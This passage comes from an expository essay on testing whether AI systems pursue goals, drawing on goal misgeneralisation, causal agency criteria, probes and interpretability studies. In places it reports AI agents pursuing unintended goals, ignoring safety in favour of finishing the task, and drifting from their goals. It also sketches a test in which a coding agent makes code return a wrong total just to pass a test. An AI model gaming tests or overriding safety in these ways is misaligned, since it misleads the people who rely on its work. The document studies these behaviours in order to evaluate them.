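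It is less clear whether that something is a lack of goal-directedness. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to be brief, in which case a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal quite effectively. The measure also assumes that the system has a goal. A thermostat would score 1 because it uses all of its very limited abilities.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures something similar, namely whether a model's errors are consistent. A model that keeps making the same mistake might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose mistakes vary is probably just unreliable. The paper calls the variable share of the error "error-incoherence". However, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a flaw in this measure when it is applied to multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's most common answer is correct, practically all of its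 error counts as variable. A model that answers a question correctly 99 times out of 100 therefore gets almost the highest possible incoherence score for that question.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, doubt that behaviour alone can show whether a system has a goal, because a system that keeps failing may lack either the ability or the goal. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same model, gpt-oss-20b, comes closest to testing whether a goal predicts what a language model does. The researchers had the model move through a grid where it needed a key to open a door. They used its moves and internal activations to estimate how much it valued each position, and assumed that it would tend to move to the neighbouring position it valued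 most. On decisions left out of the estimates, this method predicted 29.2% of the moves when the model had to answer immediately and 45.2% when it could reason first, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

The values therefore predicted little until the model had reasoned, and even afterwards they failed to predict more than half of its moves. The same method worked considerably better on the moves of a perfect planner, so the method doesn't explain all of the misses. But it uses only one step of lookahead, and a richer model of the goal might do better. To decide whether gpt-oss-20b is an agent in the sense of *Agents and Devices*, an assessor would also need to test a rule with no goal in it, such as "keep going until you hit a wall", on the same moves. If the rule predicted 50% of them correctly, the estimated values would have added nothing.

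## Testing whether behaviour follows its consequences

A rule such as "keep going until you hit a wall" can predict a system's moves as well as a goal can, as long as the walls stay where they are. Someone who only watches the system may never see a case where the two predictions differ. An assessor can create such a case by changing what the system's actions lead to, and then check whether its behaviour changes too.

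### The coin at the end of the level

A system that performs well may be pursuing a different goal from the one it appears to have. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a well-known example from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The agents learned to reach it and appeared to be pursuing it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents often missed it and ran on to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something its designers didn't intend.

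Watching more of the original levels would not have distinguished an agent that pursues the coin from one that just heads right, because both behave identically there. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that more varied training helped: agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without further information about reward, also went for the coin.

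Moving the coin doesn't show whether the original agent was aiming for the end of the level or only had a habit of moving right and jumping over whatever was in the way. One could test this by swapping the controls, so that the "right" button moves the character left. An agent that was aiming for the end would start pressing "left" if it could learn the new controls, while an agent with only the habit would keep pressing "right" and make no progress.

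### The criterion of Kenton and colleagues

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

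Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse heads left or right, and with probability $p = 0.75$ it ends up where it meant to go. Otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the ice becomes so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese should start heading left.

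Kenton and colleagues describe this with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables are what happens in one trial: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it reaches and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how that object-level variable depends on the others. The mechanism is $p$ for the square, $q$ for the cheese and the mouse's decision rule for the direction. Pushing the mouse left once changes an object-level variable. Changing the ice for every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse is then given time to learn. Only a mechanism change tests for agency, because an agent can't adapt to a change it has no way of discovering.

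The procedure for finding agents then has four steps:

1. List the object-level variables and a mechanism for each.
2. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test, each under many settings of the other four.
3. For each arrow into a decision rule, find out whether the system cares about the variable for its own sake. Cut that variable off from everything it affects, and see whether the rule still responds to changes in its mechanism. Then cut the decision off from its own effects. The response should now disappear, since adapting no longer achieves anything.
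4. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism responds in this way, and as a goal if the system cares about it for its own sake. Decisions and goals that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The mouse responds to changes in $q$ because it wants the cheese. It responds to changes in $p$ only while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so reaching a particular square is just a means of getting the cheese.

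The arrows between mechanisms can reveal influence that a simpler diagram would miss. An earlier proposal was to reward recommendation software for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, to stop it from shifting people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if developers build this model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, which changes the software's policy. The software may therefore still be adapting to its influence on people.

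Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals under five assumptions, one of which is that agents respond optimally to every change. When the assumptions fail, the procedure can go wrong. For example, it labels a person and a robot as one agent if they have exactly the same goal, and it might merge the coding agent with its user for the same reason. An assessor who omits a system's goal from the list of variables will also mistake a means to that goal for the goal itself.

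### A thermostat whose heater cools

Suppose someone replaces the bedroom heater with a unit that cools the room whenever the thermostat switches it on.

| Reading | Thermostat with the heater | Thermostat with the cooler | What would keep the room near 20 with the cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees | On | On | Off |
| 21 degrees | Off | Off | On |

At 19 degrees, the thermostat switches the unit on. The room gets colder, so the thermostat leaves it on, and the room gets colder still. In symbols,

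$$P(\text{on} \mid 19^\circ, \text{unit heats}) = P(\text{on} \mid 19^\circ, \text{unit cools}) = 1$$

and the same holds at every other reading. The thermostat's rule does not respond to what switching does, so there is no arrow into it and the thermostat is not an agent. This settles a case that the comparison of agents with devices left undecided, and it goes against the thermostat's near-perfect score for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The thermostat looks goal-directed because it copes with open windows and cold nights. But these change only the temperature it reads, and not what its switch does.

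The thermostat does pass the test if the system includes the people who designed it. If they had known that the unit would cool the room, they would have made the thermostat switch it on when the room was warm, so the rule responds to its consequences. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

This verdict on the wider system is easy to misuse. If evolution counted as part of the system, a knee-jerk reflex would also pass the test, because evolution would have produced different reflexes in a different world. Including the designers explains where the thermostat's apparent goal came from, but it does not give the thermostat a goal of its own.

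A system can also pass the test because its designers planned for that specific change. An engineer could add a line of code that reverses the thermostat's switch whenever the room cools for ten minutes with the unit on. The thermostat would then work with a cooler in place of the heater, but it would still fail if someone moved its sensor to the kitchen. An assessor should therefore try several changes, including some that the designers are unlikely to have planned for.

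### Trained models and their training

Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning like the thermostat. The policy is frozen after training, so it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the system that includes training is an agent, but the trained policy generally is not. In CoinRun, for example, training pursued the coin in the sense that it produced coin-seeking agents when the coin moved around, but the policy trained on the original levels did not pursue the coin.

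A language model's weights are usually frozen as well, so the coding agent's policy can be described as a fixed function from histories to action probabilities. This doesn't show that the agent can't adapt, since a mouse's learning could also be written as one function of everything that has happened to it. Kenton and colleagues' derivation suggests that an agent can adapt through its context. They consider a learner that repeatedly chooses a lever and receives a reward. Its second choice depends on what happened after the first, and when they merge the two rounds into one diagram, this dependence becomes an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the learner's decision rule. The derivation is the same whether the learner keeps the result in its weights or in its context. If the coding agent sees that an edit had no effect and tries something else for that reason, it has therefore adapted in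 the relevant sense.

The single reply about invoices gives the model no chance to observe consequences. The user could use the prompt to describe a change, such as a discount that another program now applies, and see whether the advice changes. A change in the advice would be weaker evidence, because the model might be matching its advice to the wording without being able to act on it.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that work through a computer's command line, much like the coding agent. They took a task that a model had solved and looked for an assumption that its solution relied on, such as being able to write to a certain folder. They then broke that assumption without telling the agent, while keeping the instruction and the marking the same. They kept a changed task only if the original reference solution failed and another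 solution worked. The percentages of tasks solved at the first attempt include:

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
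| Average of all seven models | 84.1 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

An agent that repeated the reference solution would have scored zero on the changed tasks, so the best models often adapted. Some successes, though, may come from agents whose usual approach never relied on the broken assumption. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage, because Singh and colleagues used it to create the tasks and kept only those it could solve at least once. Even so, the difference between these models and the thermostat is large.

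Adaptation still has limits. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested leading models on grid games with unreliable sensors and shifting rules. All of them did worse as the grid grew from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10. Some systems also update their weights while in use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared 14 ways of adapting a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks. Every method that kept experience in context did better on average when combined with a form of reinforcement learning. In a product that updates its weights this way, the trained model and its training process are no longer separate systems.

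### Making the outcome worthless

An assessor can also keep an action's effects the same but change their value, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes training a subject to perform an action that earns an outcome, then making that outcome worthless. The subject stops if the action is goal-directed and continues if it is habitual. With an AI agent, the experimenter can either tell it that the outcome is now worthless or set the reward to zero without telling it. The paper warns that behaviour in such simple tasks reveals little by itself, because many different processes could produce it.

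Agents that operate ordinary computer programs often carry on when they should stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that agents showed "blind goal-directedness", putting the task ahead of feasibility, safety or reliability, in 80.8% of cases on average. This behaviour may not be goal-directed, however, because an agent that keeps working on an impossible task may just have a habit of carrying out instructions.

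### Separating ability from effort

An agent that fails to adapt may lack the goal or the skill, a problem Arghal and colleagues also raise. Everitt and colleagues devised the score described earlier to distinguish between the two.

The tower task compares a model with a simulated one that makes the same errors in estimating block heights but always acts on its estimates. Suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.6, 8.2 and 6.0 cm tall, and the simulation draws errors of −0.1, −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2 cm. The estimates are then 8.9, 8.1, 8.5 and 6.2 cm, so the simulated model stacks the first and third blocks for a tower of 17.2 cm. The best tower would be 17.6 cm, and a random pair averages 15.9 cm. The average tower height across 10,000 such simulations is taken as what the real model could achieve, and matching it earns a score of 1.

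The other main tasks test different skills:

- In the thinking task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- In the planning task, it also has to build the towers. There is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chose, and a 20% chance that a message includes an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- The combined task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

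Everitt and colleagues ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks, using models available in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. No model did the planning task perfectly, but these two scored very highly on it because they did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan, so it scored lower. Longer conversations don't fully explain the shortfall, because Gemini models generally did better when they did the same small steps one after another in a single conversation than when they had to organize the steps themselves.

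Later studies have mostly looked at whether agents keep their goals. *Technical Report* (2025) found that every agent tested tended to drift further from its assigned goal when the task was long and other goals competed with the assigned one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models kept to the goal of maximizing profit in a simulated stock market, even under pressure. But they often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. An agent that reads old notes may therefore have less stable goals than its behaviour under pressure suggests. These studies don't test for unused ability, so they don't show whether newer models would measure the blocks more carefully.

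### What a record of behaviour can rule out

A system that adapts to every change an assessor tries may still behave unexpectedly after the next one. The earlier example of the medical AI and its two treatments shows how much Bellot and colleagues can infer from a record. They assume that the AI chooses what it believes is best and has accurate beliefs about its current patients.

Of these patients, 40% already have the blood pressure that the new drug would produce. All of them do well on treatment B and half do well on treatment A, so they contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's advantage. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. At one extreme, the AI might believe that they would all do well on A and badly on B, and at the other extreme the reverse. The advantage that it attributes to B must therefore lie between

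$$0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$$

With no record, the range would be −1 to 1. The record narrows it, but not enough to rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates, the range would be 0.35 to 0.55 and we could be sure the AI would choose B.

Records from several different environments narrow the range further. But if the AI learns that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't narrow the range at all. The range also widens if the AI has learned a slightly different goal, as the CoinRun agents did. For example, if it pursues its own idea of health, which is present in at least 90% of the cases where patients really do well, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.64. An assessor therefore learns more by testing a system in conditions like those it will face than by watching it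 for longer in familiar ones.

### A test for the coding agent

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the coding agent is trying to produce correct invoices or is following a routine such as "edit the file that the error message names". The engineer can make four kinds of change:

- Change what an edit does. The program now loads the invoice function from a copy in another folder, so editing the usual file has no effect.
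- Separate two possible goals. One of the tests now expects a wrong total. An agent that wants correct invoices should question the test, while one that only wants the tests to pass will make the function return the wrong total.
- Make the outcome worthless. Halfway through, a message from the user explains that another team has replaced the invoice module. The agent should stop.
- Change something irrelevant, such as the name of an unused folder. The agent's choices should stay the same.

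The test includes an irrelevant change because a system that reacts to any change could otherwise seem to be adapting. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses a similar check, with the expected action fixed before each trial and kept out of the prompt. The engineer should take the same two precautions.

The engineer should keep everything else fixed, including the instruction, model version, temperature, scaffold, tools, time limit and marking. The engineer should also restore the same code and memory file before each run, because otherwise notes from one run may contain the answer to the next. To test learning across sessions, the engineer can let the notes build up, but should then count each series of sessions as one run.

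The number of runs depends on the question. To show that the agent adapts at all, ten may be enough. Suppose that a fixed routine would get past the copied file by luck in 5% of runs. It would then succeed three or more times out of ten only about 1% of the time. It takes more runs to measure how much worse the agent does after a change. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

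$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

runs. If the coding agent's rates were those of GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, 0.888 and 0.797, the engineer would need 248 runs in each condition. With GPT-OSS-120B's rates on Endless Terminals, 0.786 and 0.294, about 13 would do. All these runs would concern a single change, so it is usually better to spread them over several.

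The engineer should find out why an agent failed before treating the failure as evidence that it has no goal. Singh and colleagues found that telling agents what had changed restored much of their lost performance. Weaker agents often came across evidence of the change but repeated the approach that had failed. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) also distinguishes between failures in which an agent chooses the wrong immediate target, misses information, lets an obstacle displace the main goal, or doesn't check its work.

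| Failure | Follow-up | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps editing the useless file | Tell it about the copy | If it now succeeds, it lacked the skill to diagnose the change |
| It knows about the copy but can't repair it | Set the repair as a separate task | If it fails again, it lacks the skill to make the repair |
| It starts tidying the tests and drops the bug | Remind it of the instruction | If it returns to the bug, it had the goal but did not keep to it |
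| It reports success without checking an invoice | Ask it to check one | If it can but usually doesn't, it is not using its full ability |
| It knows about the copy and can repair it separately, but still edits the old file | Try other changes | If this continues, it is probably following a routine |

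## Looking inside for goals, models of the world and plans

Even if the coding agent passes all the engineer's tests, it might have a stored response for each situation and not work out what an edit would do. Philosophers disagree about whether this would matter if the behaviour were the same. If it does matter, someone has to look inside the system to check.

### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an imaginary machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only so many sentences in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A vast team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line.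 After the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they are not evidence of how well this person plays chess.

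Block argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block doesn't require intelligent beings to work the way humans do, and counts Martians with very different minds as intelligent. The argument shows only that at least one way of producing sensible responses isn't intelligent. It also applies to action, because a robot's senses could deliver only finitely many inputs in a given time. A large enough table could list a good command for every combination of instructions, files and error messages, and a coding agent that used it would pass all the engineer's tests.

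Goldstein and Levinstein use the term "interpretationists" for philosophers such as Dennett and Davidson, who deny that inner structure matters in this way. Interpretationists could accept that the table has beliefs and desires. This sounds less strange if the programmers, who did all the thinking in advance, count as part of the system.

A better reply is that nobody will ever meet such a machine. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Anything that converses this well must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations, so its behaviour is still good evidence.

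Block answers that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is even possible. Amending the definition to exclude systems that need impossibly large amounts of storage or searching would concede his point, because that is a condition on what happens inside the system. Block seems right that behaviour alone can't define intelligence, though the interpretationist also seems right that behaviour is evidence of it.

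Small lookup tables do exist, however. If the coding agent recalls a published fix for a famous bug, it is behaving rather like Block's machine for that bug. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that began as a lookup table when researchers trained it to do modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. At first it got every training example right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on both, which showed that it no longer depended on memorised answers. To find out what it was doing instead, the researchers had to look inside, and they found that it now placed the numbers on a circle and added them there.

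### Goal-directed control and habit

The sceptic's worry is close to the earlier distinction between goal-directed control, which is choosing an action for its expected outcome, and acting out of habit. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding distinction is between model-based and model-free methods.

Suppose a rat can press a lever for a food pellet worth 1 or pull a chain for sugar water worth 0.6. A model-free learner keeps one number for each action and adjusts it after every attempt:

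$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward it just received and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A model-based learner stores the probability of each outcome $o$ separately from its value, and combines them when it has to choose:

$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,V(o)$$

After enough training, both learners value the lever at 1 and the chain at 0.6, and both press the lever. The experimenter then makes pellets worthless by feeding them to the rat somewhere else and making it ill afterwards. The model-based learner sets the value of pellets to zero and immediately switches to the chain. The model-free learner still values the lever at 1. If its learning rate is 0.2, that value falls to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 over the next three presses, and it switches to the chain only after the third.

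This is why making an outcome worthless is a useful test. The example also suggests looking inside a system for a record of what leads to what and a separate record of what is worth having, both of which affect its choices. Butlin's claim that some artificial systems act for reasons rests on this kind of control. A thermostat has a set point, which looks a little like a value, but it has no record of what its switch does to the room.

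The term "model-free" can be misleading because it describes the training method, not what the system ends up doing. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by a model-free method. They used its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, to predict which way it would push the boxes. Altering these activations changed its route. Likewise, rewarding a coding model for passing tests may produce a planner or a collection of habits, and developers can't tell which from the training method alone.

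### The world-model theorem

A system that is good at enough different tasks must at least contain the information that a model-based learner uses. Richens and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions, whose effects have fixed probabilities. Someone gives it goals, which can involve up to $n$ steps in sequence, and for every such goal it must come close to the best possible chance of success:

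$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

The theorem is that the agent's choices alone are then enough to estimate how the environment behaves. The estimate improves as the goals get longer and as $\delta$, the permitted shortfall, gets smaller.

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets to infer probabilities. Suppose that restarting a server works 70% of the time, and we want to find out whether the agent's choices reflect this. We give it the goal of restarting the server ten times and having either at most $r$ or more than $r$ restarts work, and its first action must show which of the two it is attempting. If $r$ is 6, "more than six" is the better bet, with a 65% chance. If $r$ is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a 62% chance. A competent agent therefore switches between 6 and 7, from which we can infer that the probability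 is about 0.7. In this example, it would have to switch at the same point for any $\delta$ below 0.38. By repeating this for every state and action, we can recover a complete predictive model.

Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that pursues only one-step goals doesn't need such a model. It has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. The theorem requires competence at every goal in a very large family, so it doesn't apply to the thermostat or to a program that can fix only one kind of bug. It also doesn't directly cover the coding agent, because that agent can't see the whole state of its environment.

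A more important limitation is that the theorem shows only that a model can be recovered from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses one. Block's programmers could write a table with the right choice for every goal, and the bets would still yield an accurate model. The theorem therefore can't be used to distinguish goal-directed control from an enormous collection of habits.

### Reading inner states as beliefs

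Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting Systems as Solving POMDPs*, start from a system's inner states instead. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state.) They assign to each inner state $m$ a set of probabilities $\psi_m$, which represent what the system believes when it is in that state. If an observation $o$ moves the system from $m$ to $m'$, the beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires. When the hidden fact $h$ stays the same, this means

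$$\psi_{m'}(h) = \frac{\psi_m(h)\,P(o \mid h)}{\sum_{k}\psi_m(k)\,P(o \mid k)}$$

The system must also act in the best way given those beliefs.

The earlier bug is equally likely to be in the invoice function or the tax module. An agent with one bit of memory starts in state 0, edits the invoice function, moves to state 1 if the edit fails, and then edits the tax module. We can read state 0 as a belief that the odds are even and state 1 as certainty that the bug is in the tax module. State 1 can't mean certainty that the bug is in the invoice function, because a failed edit there rules that out. So the way a system changes limits what its states can mean, but usually leaves more than one possible meaning. McGregor and colleagues showed that even a system that does nothing interesting fits some description of this kind.

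Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a simpler check that can rule agency out but can't establish it. They divide systems into three classes by how the output $R$ depends on the input $I$, with some random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Class I:}\quad & R_t = \alpha_t I_t + \varepsilon_t \\
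\text{Class II:}\quad & R_t = \mathcal{T}[I_t] + \varepsilon_t \\
\text{Class III:}\quad & R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

A Class I system only scales its input up or down. A Class II system transforms the input by a fixed rule $\mathcal{T}$ and may have memory. In a Class III system, the rule changes in response to what the system has done, and only these systems can be agents. Kagan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Under a repeating voltage, an ordinary memristor keeps tracing the same loop, so it has memory but doesn't adapt. When the memristor is allowed to slowly adjust its own sensitivity, the loop drifts.

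This has the advantage of being measurable in anything from a circuit to a dish of neurons. But the classes are hard to apply even to a thermostat, which appears among the examples of both Class I and Class II. The simulated thermostat switches according to a timer whatever its input, unlike one that controls a room. The bedroom thermostat belongs in Class II, because between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees its output depends on what it was doing before.

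A deeper problem is that the line between Class II and Class III depends on what the assessor counts as a system's state and what counts as its rule. The adjustable memristor also follows a fixed rule if its sensitivity is part of its state. The coding agent belongs in Class II if its notes are part of its state, and in Class III if they are part of its rule. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on a frame of reference because that would make agency a matter of perspective. But their test requires the assessor to decide which changes count as changes to the rule, and that decision is part of choosing a frame.

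### What a probe can show

Researchers can look for particular information inside a neural network. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that uses only the network's activations to predict some fact, such as whether a sentence is true.

In the best-known example, Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this alone doesn't show that the model keeps track of the board. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to work out the board from that list.

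To say that information $z$ is decodable from activations $h$ means that some probe $g$ can recover it. To say that the system uses the information means that its action $a$ would change if we changed that information and nothing else:

$$\text{decodable: } g(h) \approx z \qquad\qquad \text{used: } P(a \mid \mathrm{do}(h_{z \to z'})) \neq P(a \mid h)$$

The term "do" marks an intervention, in which researchers alter the activations directly. Li and colleagues altered the model's activations to represent a piece of the other colour on a square. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This is good evidence that the model uses the information the probe found. Xu and Rivera used a classifier to identify, from a model's activations, how they had trained it. They had no such evidence that the model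 uses this information, and it may not.

Interventions can also mislead. An edit may have no effect because the network holds the same information elsewhere, or it may have an effect only because it disrupted the network. To check for disruption, researchers need to make comparable edits that should change nothing.

Probes also find only what researchers test for. In the Othello model, a simple probe is much more accurate when it classifies pieces by whether they belong to the player about to move than by whether they are black or white. A researcher who tested only for color might have decided that the model had no clear representation of the board. Newer methods depend less on guessing what to test for. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once, without anyone specifying the features in advance. In 2026, researchers also trained language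 models to answer ordinary questions about another network's activations. Such methods are good at suggesting what a network represents, but researchers still need interventions to find out how the network uses those representations.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues examined the behaviour and activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and a goal, and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes without loops. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Every move was optimal on open floors, compared with two thirds in the densest mazes.

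They then rotated the grids, reflected them, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes should make no difference to an agent heading for the goal, and over 300 pairs of grids, none had a statistically significant effect. The model's success therefore doesn't seem to come from a preference for, say, moving right, as the CoinRun agents' success might have.

Adding a key gave a less tidy result.

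| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, so the key is needed | 100% | 100% |
| There is no door, so the key is useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| There are two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

The model handled the necessary key almost perfectly, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves in that grid were optimal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from text about games that keys usually help. The attraction to keys could be a weak second goal or merely an association, and we can't tell which from these runs. One could test this by telling the model that picking up the key ends the game in failure. If it still moved towards the key, an association would be more likely.

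Arghal and colleagues looked for a map inside the model by taking activations from three positions just before it began to reason. They used a probe to predict what was in a given square from these activations and the square's coordinates. It was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was right 39.1% of the time on the same grids. The map was imprecise, and the probe often marked several squares around the real goal as the goal. Even on the largest grids, the probe's best guess for the position of the model or the goal was less than two steps off on average. It was much worse at locating walls.

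They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder had to predict all ten at once, so that it couldn't guess one move and then continue with plausible moves.

| Moves that had to be right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The first five | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the model's next move easier to decode but its longer plan harder to decode, and it reduced the accuracy of the map from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think that, as the model reasons, it shifts from representing its surroundings to choosing its next step.

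Making the decoder larger did not improve its overall performance, which suggests that it wasn't solving the mazes itself. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because someone who knew only that people and programs in mazes tend to keep going in the same direction would also do better than chance at predicting five moves. The evidence that the model has a long plan is therefore weaker than the evidence that it has settled on its next move.

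The decoded map might explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% on average would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. A person with a bad map can make similar mistakes and still have a destination. But there are only four possible moves, and often two are good, so a wrong move will quite often be right on another map by chance. Repeating the calculation with maps from unrelated grids would help show how much of the figure is due to chance. Conversely, most moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid, so the model must have had better information than the probe could extract.

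Arghal and colleagues also intervened on the model by replacing its activations for one 7-by-7 grid with those for another that called for a different move. When they replaced activations in any one of three layers, the model's move never changed in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had found the map. The move did change when they replaced activations in all the layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. In 144 control cases, where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same.

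This shows that the procedure didn't simply break the model, but not that the model relies on the map the probe found. The grid is still in the prompt, so the model may be able to reread it even if a copy elsewhere is changed. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is almost the same as putting a different grid in the prompt.

The probe finds where the goal square is, but even if the model certainly used this map, it could represent the square without aiming to reach it. In terms of the rat, Arghal and colleagues looked mostly for $P(o \mid a)$ and not for $V(o)$. To find something like a value, researchers would have to change how strongly the model favors a square without changing its map, and see whether it goes somewhere else.

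### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a plan that a model does use. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It could have written the line one word at a time and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen the rhyme first and written towards it.

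To find out, they built a simplified copy of the network out of features that people can interpret more easily. Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point in the original model, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

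The earlier words in the line changed to suit the new ending, so the model was using the planned word to choose them. This matters for the objection that language models "only predict the next word", because a representation of a later word can affect which token Claude produces now, even though it produces one token at a time.

This intervention may have worked when the single-layer changes in the maze didn't because each of Anthropic's features can affect many layers of the network. Changing one feature therefore changes the information in many places. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the information about the grid is also spread across layers.

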